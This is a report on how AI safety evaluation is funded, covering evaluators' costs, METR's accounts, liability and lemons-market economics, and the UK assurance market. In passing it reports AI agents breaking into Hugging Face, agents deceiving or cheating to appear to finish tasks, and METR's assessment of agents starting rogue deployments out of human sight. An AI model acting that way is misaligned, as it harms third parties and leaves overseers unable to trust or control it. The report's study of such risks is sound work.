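# Paying for AI safety evaluation: public-private funding models and the market for assurance

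## What AI evaluators do and who pays them now

AI safety evaluation is the testing of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. The companies that build these systems do most of it themselves. Non-profit research groups, specialist firms and government institutes do the rest, examining models before or after release and publishing some of their findings. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four of these outside organisations access to its internal systems. It was under pressure after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

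Outside evaluation requires researchers, computing power and secure premises, and there is no agreement on who should pay for them. Developers could pay, as companies pay their financial auditors, or the money could come from businesses that buy AI products, insurers that cover them, philanthropic donors or taxpayers. Some advocates expect demand for trustworthy AI to make evaluation an ordinary commercial service that needs little outside money. Whether that is plausible depends partly on what the work involves and who buys it now.

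### Evaluation, audit and assurance

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. One example is asking a model to find and exploit a software flaw. An audit checks a developer's practice against a stated standard, either the developer's own claims or the requirements of a rule, using information the public cannot see. Audits often include evaluations, but an auditor may also spend much of the time reading internal records and interviewing staff. Assurance is the wider service of producing evidence that lets others trust a system, and it includes evaluation, audit and certification.

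Terminology varies in this field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation running it, "verification" for confirming a particular claim, and "assessment" for either or both. It defines an audit as requiring deep access to non-public information, and says that frontier auditing of this kind does not yet exist. However, it counts a 2025 review by the non-profit evaluator METR, of a risk report by the developer Anthropic, among the first to reach the lowest of its four levels of assurance. Several of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that carry out assessments, so they have a stake in the field's growth.

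A third-party evaluator is an organisation that assesses an AI system and is neither its developer nor its customer. Much of the argument about funding concerns third-party evaluators of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues count a developer as frontier if its models are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Evaluators of these developers look mainly for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI agents.

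Enterprise assurance is a separate trade that covers AI products as businesses and public bodies use them, and the setting matters as much as the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening may warrant an independent check. An employer can commission that check for its own hiring tool, but it can rarely test the underlying model in depth because the developer holds the necessary information.

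### From access agreement to published report

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists three functions of third-party assessments in its report on the subject. The first is confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's own tests by repeating them or by reviewing the method and reasoning. The second is robustness, in which the assessor examines the same safety claims using methods of its own choosing. The third is supplementation, in which the assessor contributes specialist knowledge or extra staff, and the Forum acknowledges that this work is less about evaluating safety claims. A developer that pays for supplementation is buying labour for its own safety team, so only confirmation and robustness give the public independent evidence.

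METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is an example of a large independent assessment. METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it carried out the assessment.

Evaluators and AI companies first agree on access. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators typically work under custom, confidential contracts, so lawyers and senior researchers have to negotiate each new engagement before testing begins. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, published the terms of a recent agreement to work at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, test four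 claims about whether models could covertly subvert their developers, and publish two reports. OpenAI will supply models, training data, tools and computing power. If all six work full time, this assessment of one company will take 24 person-months of scarce specialist labour.

The evaluator then needs access and a safe way to use it. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information about how staff used them. Such access is rare. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most third-party evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems. Deeper access costs more because the evaluator has to protect what it learns. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a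 secure on-site environment. Evaluators also have to defend their own systems. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Building the tests is slow work for skilled people. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR made with the research organisation Epoch AI, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Some of those programs would take a human expert weeks to recreate. Someone has to devise each task, confirm that it is solvable and write a reliable way of scoring it, and METR has previously offered outsiders bounties to do this work. The expense recurs because evaluators have to retire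 tests that become too easy for newer models.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that fully repeating a developer's evaluations takes substantial time and computing power. Long agent tasks are expensive to run because a single attempt can take hours and a reliable result needs many attempts. METR wrote its own software, called Hawk, to run evaluations at scale in the cloud. The organization pays for only part of the computing because developers give it free tokens, the units of text they use to measure and bill for use of their models. The developers bear the cost of those tokens, so it does not appear as spending in METR's accounts.

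Raw scores then need interpretation. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to have finished them, so a success rate means little until someone has checked for cheating. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR had another AI system check the model's reasoning for cheating. OpenAI also answered what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish that the measurements were not misleading. For the four-company report, METR also studied incidents that the companies had privately reported to it. Automation can do some of the reading, but senior researchers still have to decide what the evidence supports, and they are the hardest part of the budget to expand quickly.

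Writing up an evaluation takes time because the report has to inform the public without giving away secrets. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to document their method, specify the configuration they tested and state the uncertainty, but to withhold details that would enable misuse. The developer usually has a say in what is published too. Under the Apollo agreement, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Each request takes staff time on both sides.

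METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Because such a finding will soon be out of date, the assessment has to be repeated. METR presents the report as a demonstration that an evaluator can assess a company periodically rather than at each model release.

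Periodic assessment depends on evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, methods, computing power, secure facilities and access that an evaluator keeps between reports. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) illustrates how hard this capacity is to build with project funding. All twelve of the African evaluation projects in the paper ran on research grants, credits from AI providers or other resources with an end date. None documented having dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate of several years together. Kenya's AI safety institute came closest, with a team and a mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing. The paper treats this as a structural mismatch that larger grants of the same kind would not fix. A funder could pay the full cost of one report, and the evaluator could still have no staff when the next model is released.

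### The five kinds of payer

Developers are the most obvious source of money. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations of frontier models typically happen when a developer opts in to one or commissions and pays for it, and in both cases the developer controls the terms. One example of a commercial arrangement is Anthropic's 2026 agreement with Accenture, a consulting company that is setting up an evaluation practice. The free tokens that METR receives are a payment in kind that a developer can withdraw.

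Payments from customers are less visible. The nearest current example is Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks. According to its *support us* page, Epoch AI aims to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants would and spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. One partner was EPRI, an electricity research institute that wanted better estimates of the energy AI will need. EPRI paid an organisation that evaluates models, but it bought a forecast, so the example is weak evidence that customers will pay for safety testing.

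Investors fund evaluators in the expectation of later revenue. Goodfire, a venture-backed company that studies the internal workings of models, is one of the four assessors that OpenAI took on in November. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work there is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although the company will also publish its findings. Venture capital can pay for staff and tools years before fees arrive, but it cannot replace those fees, because investors eventually want a return, which has to come from developers or customers.

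Philanthropists provide much of the funding for non-profit evaluators. METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund selected projects. METR also lists The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters.

Governments also pay for evaluation, and some run their own evaluation institutes. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, has a technical assistance contract with METR on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR says the contract supplies a small part of its income.

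Public and private money can also combine in a public-private partnership, where a public body and a private organisation both commit resources, have a say in the work, and bear some of the risk that it fails. An ordinary government purchase lacks this shared control, because the agency specifies what it wants, pays for it, and leaves delivery to the supplier. The European AI Office's contract looks like a purchase. METR's relationship with the UK's AI Security Institute may be closer to a partnership, since METR names the institute as both a funder and an organisation it works with, but that depends on how the two share decisions and risks.

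*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, makes a related distinction between four ways of developing evaluations: development by a government itself, collaboration between government and contractors, grants to third parties, and development by AI companies. Collaboration with contractors is the most likely of these to become a partnership, but only if the contractor contributes its own resources and bears some of the risk. Public supervision is different from partnership. Brundage and colleagues want private bodies to carry out audits while governments set minimum standards and penalise negligent auditors, which a government could do without helping to pay for any audits.

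Under a voluntary industry pledge, a company largely decides for itself what keeping its promise means. OpenAI has tied its November assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 and that no agency can enforce. thezvi says the assessments may satisfy the Accord but argues that they fall short of a stronger promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Voluntary pledges commit no public money and give evaluators no reliable budget.

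### A map of funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the broadest evidence on who runs and funds frontier evaluations. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. The study traced each of the 519 evaluations cited in those cards, about seven per card, to the organisation that ran it and then to that organisation's funders.

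Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, leaving roughly 166 by outsiders. The study describes this outside layer as thin, with the same evaluators appearing in the cards of several developers. In some cases a developer funds the evaluator that helps to assess it. The evaluators' funding comes repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the study found significantly more concentration than chance allocation would produce. If one large funder changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose income together, and several developers could lose the outside checks they cite.

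The 68% figure is a share of evaluations and does not directly measure money or effort. A benchmark that takes an afternoon and an investigation that occupies six people for four months could each count as one evaluation. The map also relies on what developers, evaluators and funders choose to disclose, as its authors acknowledge. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards sometimes leave out the names of outside evaluators, which could make the outside share look smaller than it is. Unpublished internal tests would make it look larger. Where a developer funds an evaluator and neither discloses it, the map will understate how often assessed companies pay for their own assessment.

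System cards also leave out much independent work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML 2026 study, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 separate evaluations by outside researchers, covering matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Researchers can do such work without any agreement with the developer, and developers have no obligation to cite it. The funding map is therefore best read as covering only the evaluations that developers present with their releases. For those evaluations, the findings that outsiders do little of the work and that their funding comes from few sources look solid, but the exact percentage is less certain.

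### METR's finances

METR, which became a standalone non-profit only in December 2023, is an example of the philanthropic model. The figures below are from its 2024 tax filing, as summarised on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page.

| METR in 2024 | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Contributions | 13,603,035 |
| Investment income | 36,120 |
| Income from services | 0 |
| Total expenses | 8,234,524 |
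| of which executive pay and other salaries | 4,080,637 |
| Net assets at year end | 5,404,631 |

Contributions made up 99.7% of METR's revenue in 2024, and pay came to about half of its spending. Its year-end assets equaled the year's surplus to the dollar, which suggests that it started the year with no reserves. Those assets would have covered about eight months of spending at the 2024 rate.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. This figure is not directly comparable with the $13.6 million METR received in 2024, because donors may pay commitments over several years and may attach conditions, such as progress with a project, while the contributions in a tax filing belong to a single year. If donors pay the $71 million over two years, it adds $35.5 million a year. Over five years, it adds $14.2 million a year, only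 slightly more than METR received in 2024.

METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for the organisation in October of that year, as part of a joint award of about $38 million. METR recorded only $13.6 million in contributions from all donors in 2024, so at least about $3 million of the Audacious money must have fallen outside that year's accounts, even if no one else gave anything.

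American accounting rules complicate the comparison further. A non-profit that uses accrual accounting generally records an unconditional promise in full when the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives over several years, and records a conditional promise only once it has met the conditions. Reported contributions can therefore rise sharply one year and fall sharply the next even if the organisation's work doesn't change. METR's annual spending and the years for which donors have promised support are better guides than either headline figure to how much evaluation it can sustain.

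METR accepts no money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?* page, none from the employees of frontier developers either. People disagree about whether the free tokens and its working relations with developers compromise it anyway. Its accounts show no income from services in 2024, which is the most telling entry on whether there is a market for evaluation. Four of the largest AI companies have since given METR, which is funded by donations, access to their internal models. This is good evidence that developers see some value in outside assessment, but it doesn't show what they would pay for it.

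## Why companies would buy evaluation, and why they might buy too little

The case for a self-sustaining market in AI evaluation has four premises. Failures of AI systems are expensive for the developers that build them and the customers that use them. Evaluation makes those failures less likely, or lets a developer prove that its product is better than a rival's. Buyers can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Finally, buyers will pay enough to cover the evaluator's costs. If all four hold, evaluators can live on fees, as financial auditors do. If any fails, companies will buy less evaluation than is worth having, or the wrong kind.

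Most of the evidence on these premises is theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review by an international group of experts, acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It based its concern about underinvestment on economic principles and studies of other fields.

### Who bears the cost of a failure

A developer can have a financial reason to make its model safer even if nobody blames it for an accident. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to a model to several competing firms. His example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice would damage the agencies' reputations without directly harming the developer's. But a safer model saves the agencies money, so the developer can charge them more for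 access. Competition helps too, because each agency wants lower costs than its rivals. In the model, this generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

The developer itself may spend too little. It pays the whole cost of its safety work but negotiates a fee with each agency separately, so it receives only part of what the work saves them. Where the agencies pay by subscription and also do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer invests roughly a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would be best for the industry. φ is the developer's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how well its general safety work transfers to the agencies' particular tasks. If both are one-half, the developer invests about a quarter of the best amount. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but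 they can't arrange this when each negotiates separately.

Tsoy's model covers safety spending in general, not just evaluation, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It therefore applies better to enterprise assurance than to the evaluation of frontier models.

The main objection to the first premise is that much of the harm falls on people who are neither developers nor customers. Economists call this an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm but has no part in the sale. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

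*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that private incentives favour speed and that markets systematically undervalue verification, meaning checks that an AI system's work serves its human users. It proposes making companies liable for the harm their systems cause, so that verification can save them from paying damages. This would give companies a considerably stronger reason to buy evaluation, but only if they are able to pay the damages.

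Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why a company might spend too little on safety. Suppose a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident p(x), and an accident causes a loss L. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral company with assets y, which are less than L, will instead minimise x + p(x)y, because it cannot lose more than it has. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

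*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among companies that sell AI legal help. Many are young and have little money, and they often use contracts to limit their liability. Their users are also badly placed to sue, since many turned to AI because they lacked legal expertise and couldn't afford a lawyer. A large frontier developer can pay ordinary claims, so its limited ability to pay matters mainly in a catastrophe, which is the kind of harm frontier evaluators mostly look for.

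*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence that companies behave as Shavell predicts. It also points out that a company has no interest in insuring against liabilities it will never have to pay, so insurance will not solve the problem unless the law requires companies to buy it.

The form of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that limited assets reduce a company's incentive to take care by less under negligence, because a company that takes proper care avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. A court could count independent evaluation as part of proper care. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that audits let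 companies document reasonable care before anything goes wrong.

No one yet knows what courts will require of frontier developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that lawsuits have a vital role in addressing many AI harms, but doubts that they are a good way to govern frontier development. Judges and juries would have to define the standard of care, including for harm that a customer causes by misusing a model. If a developer cannot predict that standard, it will not know which evaluation would satisfy it.

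### Whether evaluation prevents failures

The best evidence that evaluation reduces failures comes from government testing. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a developer expecting an outside review may invest in safeguards earlier. The tests are good evidence that outsiders can find problems developers miss, but weaker evidence for a market, because governments ran them.

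An evaluation also prevents harm only if the developer acts on it, and acting can be expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. An evaluation can therefore cost the developer more than its price, because the developer may also have to retrain the model or postpone a launch.

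Evaluation methods may also not support the conclusions that buyers want. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can correctly apply a method that cannot answer the question. They want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists, which would make the report harder to sell. They also argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, so each model update would reduce the value of the evaluation the developer had bought.

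Defenders of the market can reply that an evaluation may be worth buying because it proves quality, even if it prevents no accident. According to Brundage and colleagues, careful developers now spend more on safety than careless ones, who can make the same claims. A developer that passes a rigorous audit could use the result to win contracts, particularly from governments and regulated industries. Its customers could also spend less on investigating the product themselves.

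### Whether buyers can judge quality

This reply draws on Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which explains how good products can disappear from a market when sellers know more than buyers. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) explains that buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, and owners of good cars withdraw if that price is too low.

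The same could happen with AI products. Suppose half are carefully made and worth $100 to a buyer, and the other half are carelessly made and worth $60. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $80. If a careful product costs $90 to supply, its makers leave the market, and buyers then pay no more than $60 for what remains. Buyers and careful makers would both have been better off trading the careful product at, say, $95.

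Careful sellers may not be able to solve the problem by publishing their own test results. In the lemons market modeled in *Credible Persuasion* (2022), no disclosure by the seller that would improve the outcome can be credible. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) shows that a third party can do better. In its model, a vehicle regulator helps buyers learn a car's true quality, and everyone except the owners of lemons becomes willing to sell. An independent evaluator could do the same for AI if buyers believe it.

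Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people respond to information about the quality of AI systems. Participants worked on three kinds of task over ten rounds, and in each round could do the work themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. The researchers varied the share of bad systems and how much participants could learn about the systems. Some participants saw nothing about quality, some saw each system's accuracy, and some saw both its accuracy and the quality of its data, which determined how well the system would generalise.

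Showing people only the systems' accuracy helped them avoid bad ones, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it did not change how often they delegated. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did around 20% worse than if they had always delegated. These results are encouraging for a developer that wants to take customers from a less careful rival, but they give less reason to hope that evaluation will greatly expand the use of AI and pay for itself that way. Corporate buyers may behave differently from participants in an experiment.

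Evidence from other industries is also mixed. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which buyers paid considerably more for quality that a credible third party had verified, and studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices. Public report cards for healthcare providers also changed behaviour, but they led some providers to select patients by risk. An AI developer could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to do well on.

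All of this assumes that buyers can trust the evaluation, but its quality is also uncertain. *AI Certification* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of attribute that buyers struggle to observe. Individual buyers have difficulty judging a "credence" attribute, but an organised third party can collect the data to do so. No outsider can judge a "Potemkin" attribute without inside information. The thoroughness of a frontier evaluation has features of both, because a customer reading a favourable report can rarely tell how hard the evaluator looked or what the developer withheld.

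Buyers will learn little from experience about the quality of evaluations for rare accidents. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, an evaluator that misses the danger will still look right 99 times out of 100. Akerlof's argument then applies to the evaluators. Careful ones cost more, but buyers cannot tell them from careless ones, so they choose the cheaper evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation could become a commodity, reduced to checklists without scientific rigour. This could happen even if every evaluator were honest, so it is a separate problem from the bias that may arise when a developer chooses and pays its own assessor.

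Other professions have dealt with this problem by controlling who may practise. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, recommends professional associations for AI assurers that would vet applicants, publish lists of members, investigate complaints and expel those who break the rules. It predicts in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that demand will grow as the quality of assurers improves. Professional associations are a reasonable long-term answer, but Kalkar and colleagues find that the criteria and institutions for accrediting AI evaluators do not exist yet. Someone would have to pay to create them before buyers had much reason to trust the market.

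### Whether the fees would cover the costs

One evaluation can replace many smaller investigations, which is the best reason to think fees could cover its cost. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses and government agencies could rely on a shared assessment instead of each trying to examine a frontier model alone. If 400 customers would otherwise each spend $50,000 on their own checks, together they could pay for a $20 million evaluation and get much better evidence.

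But each customer would prefer the other 399 to pay. Once an evaluator publishes its findings, anyone can use them at no extra cost, including customers who contributed nothing. Economists call such findings a public good, and they call the temptation to let others pay the free-rider problem. Rival developers benefit too. Brundage and colleagues consider learning across the industry a major advantage of auditing, since an auditor that works with several companies can spread effective safeguards among them. But a developer that paid for the work might prefer its rivals not to have those safeguards.

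An evaluator could avoid free riders by selling its findings privately, but the people most exposed to harm from a model would then learn nothing unless they paid. Alternatively, the developer could pay for the evaluation, publish the results and recover the money through higher prices. Financial auditing works this way, and customers do not need to organise themselves. But in Tsoy's model, a developer that bargains with its customers may recover only part of what they gain. It recovers nothing from people who are not its customers. Brundage and colleagues also note that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones bear a cost that the others avoid.

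People who work in the field mostly agree that demand is too low. At a workshop described in the Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, 52% of attendees named low demand among the biggest gaps, and the organisation attributes the low demand largely to a lack of market incentives. The UK government has found both demand and supply below their potential. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that people interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and, in particular, liability. Even the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), which expects a very large market, says most assurance technologies still need investment in research and development to operate at scale. Many of these people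 sell or promote assurance and would gain from higher demand, so their opinions are only moderate evidence that companies buy too little.

### A $20 million evaluation

An evaluation can be worth more than it costs and still find no buyer. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing an accident with losses of $10 billion. A $20 million evaluation would lead the developer to fix some problems and reduce the chance to 0.5%. If the accident happened, the developer would bear $1 billion of the loss through damages, lost business and repairs, and other people would bear the other $9 billion.

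The expected benefit of the evaluation is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss. For society as a whole, this is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million. For the developer, it is 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million. The evaluation costs $20 million, so buying it would leave society $30 million better off but the developer $15 million worse off. A developer that cares only about its expected profit will not buy it.

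Even an evaluation that removed the danger completely would save the developer only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which is half the evaluation's price. Solving the problem requires changing the developer's share of the loss, the price that customers pay, or the cost of the evaluation to the developer.

| Situation | Developer's gain ($ million) | Gain after paying $20 million | Does it buy? |
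|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears $1 billion of the loss | 5 | −15 | No |
| Developer is liable for $4 billion and can pay | 20 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Developer is liable for $10 billion and can pay | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Developer is liable for $10 billion but has only $1 billion | 5 | −15 | No |
| Developer bears $1 billion, but assessed products earn $20 million more | 25 | 5 | Yes |

Higher liability gives the developer a financial reason to buy the evaluation once it has at least $4 billion at stake, because 0.005 × $4 billion is $20 million, the cost of the evaluation. A tenfold increase in legal liability does not change that incentive for a company with only $1 billion, which is consistent with Shavell's argument.

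These figures assume strict liability. Suppose instead that a negligence rule applies, and that the evaluation and the resulting fixes count as proper care. A developer with $2 billion at stake then expects to lose $20 million (1%) if it skips the evaluation and nothing if it buys one, so it breaks even at $2 billion instead of $4 billion. The disadvantage is that if an accident still happened after the evaluation, the victims would have no claim against the developer.

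How much more customers will pay depends partly on how much of the loss would fall on them. Suppose they would bear $2 billion of the $9 billion that the developer would not, and outsiders would bear the other $7 billion. The evaluation is then worth $10 million to customers and $5 million to the developer, so even together they have no reason to spend $20 million on it. They would break even if customers bore $3 billion. If the developer could recover only half of its customers' gain through higher prices, customers would have to bear $6 billion for the developer to break even.

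With these figures, the developer and its customers must together bear at least 40% of the loss for the evaluation to pay for itself. That is plausible for a hiring tool whose failures lead to lawsuits against the employers that use it. It is much less plausible for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because almost all the victims would be outsiders.

Customers might also pay more for an evaluated product because the evaluation looks reassuring. A developer that takes $20 million of profit from its rivals this way will buy the evaluation, but the rivals' loss cancels out its gain, so society benefits only from the reduction in risk. A less thorough evaluation that customers found equally reassuring would earn the developer the same amount. Customer demand can therefore lead developers to buy poor evaluations, unless customers can tell them from good ones.

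A subsidy would close the gap too. If a funder covered a little over $15 million of the cost, the developer would buy the evaluation, and society would still be about $30 million better off. Tsoy reaches a similar conclusion about safety spending in general. In his model, fines increase safety investment but reduce companies' profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both investment and profits but require public money. He suggests that taxes on the companies could finance part of a subsidy to the developer, which would help solve the collective-action problem among its customers.

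The example depends on probabilities that no one can yet measure well. If the evaluation reduced the chance of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit to society would be $10 million, and it would not be worth buying. The example also leaves out the cost of fixing problems or delaying a release, which would make the developer even less willing to pay. Developers are therefore likely to underinvest in evaluation where outsiders bear most of the harm, but this does not mean that every evaluation deserves a subsidy.

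### Who has to prove that a model is safe

Some critics object to evaluation regimes no matter who pays for them. They argue that these regimes put the burden of proof on the public, because a developer may go ahead unless someone else shows that its model is dangerous, and charities and taxpayers often pay for that work. The critics think developers should have to prove their work is safe before they continue, especially since many experts consider human extinction possible. They also worry that evaluation draws money and attention away from the campaign for laws that would require this proof.

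Defenders reply that the burden already falls on the public wherever the law lets companies release a product without permission. Evaluators did not create that situation, and their findings may help persuade legislators to change it. Defenders also see today's voluntary evaluations as preparation for stricter rules, because a law that requires proof of safety needs methods for examining that proof and people who can apply them. The United States built up its regulation of medicines over decades before a 1962 law required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

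The reply is convincing about the need for capacity, but less convincing about what current methods can prove. The UK's AI Security Institute says its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. If a law required proof of safety today, evaluators could not provide it for the most serious risks, so the requirement would amount to a ban, which some of the critics would welcome.

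Moving the burden of proof would also change the developer's incentives. If the developer in the example could not release its model without an evaluation, it would compare the $20 million with its entire expected profit from the model, and would probably pay. But because it would be buying permission to sell, it would want the cheapest evaluation that the regulator would accept. The regulator, instead of the customer, would have to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

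## How large the market for AI assurance is

In November 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a detailed estimate of the country's AI assurance market, using economic analysis it commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. According to the report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed about 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. The total is large for a young industry, but it covers far more than independent testing of frontier models.

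### What the UK study counted

DSIT divides the suppliers into four groups: 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists for whom assurance is a core product, and 33 "in-house adopters". The main report presents these numbers as estimates, and a separate annex by Frontier Economics covers how the firms were identified. The report puts London's share of suppliers between 47% and 69%, which suggests that the data on individual firms are incomplete. The count excludes non-profits and universities because they do not sell commercial services, so a non-profit like METR would not be counted even if it were British.

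Developers are important buyers of assurance and also the largest group of suppliers. DSIT suggests that they supply so much because they have information about their own models that outsiders lack. Developers therefore account for part of the £1.01 billion, while specialists contribute £0.36 billion, a little over a third. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. It also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" alongside the 524, without explaining the difference. The smaller number may leave out foreign companies that sell in Britain.

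Much of what these firms sell is advice. DSIT describes two groups of products. One is consulting, training and help with procedures, and the other is technical tools for assessing AI systems. A company that hires a consultant to write its AI policy counts as a customer even if nobody tests a model. Businesses also know the procedural work much better. DSIT found that 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is much closer than risk assessment to what frontier evaluators do.

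The £1.01 billion is gross value added (GVA), not sales. GVA is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy from others, so it consists mostly of wages and profits. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study* reports that British AI companies earned £10.6 billion from AI in a year and contributed £3.7 billion in GVA, or about 35p for each pound of sales. At that ratio, assurance firms would have sales of about £2.9 billion, but at the 60p of GVA per pound that large AI companies generate, sales would be £1.7 billion.

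DSIT's best evidence of growth is that the number of specialist assurance companies rose from 17 in the government's 2023 study to 84. But the earlier study covered the whole AI sector, and a search specifically for assurance companies would probably have found more of them even if the market had not grown.

### The projections for 2035

DSIT says the UK market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that this figure is also GVA and assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. Growth from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035 works out to about 18.5% a year.

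Frontier Economics expects the market to reach £6.53 billion even if many of today's barriers remain. Its projection is therefore closer to a forecast without new policy, and it cannot show how much government support would add. In his foreword to the DSIT report, however, the responsible minister wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken".

Few young industries keep their early growth rate for another decade. To meet the projection, AI assurance would have to become more than 60% larger than the UK's mature cybersecurity assurance industry, which DSIT values at nearly £4 billion. But DSIT points out that demand for assurance follows the use of AI, which is also growing quickly. The projection is plausible, but it is based on only five years of growth in a market that barely existed when that period began.

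In September 2025 the UK government published a much higher forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035, if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed. This implies growth of about 30% a year. The forecast still started from the 2024 estimate of 524 firms and £1.01 billion, so the increase reflects a more optimistic assumption rather than higher sales. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, January 2026) still used the same starting point.

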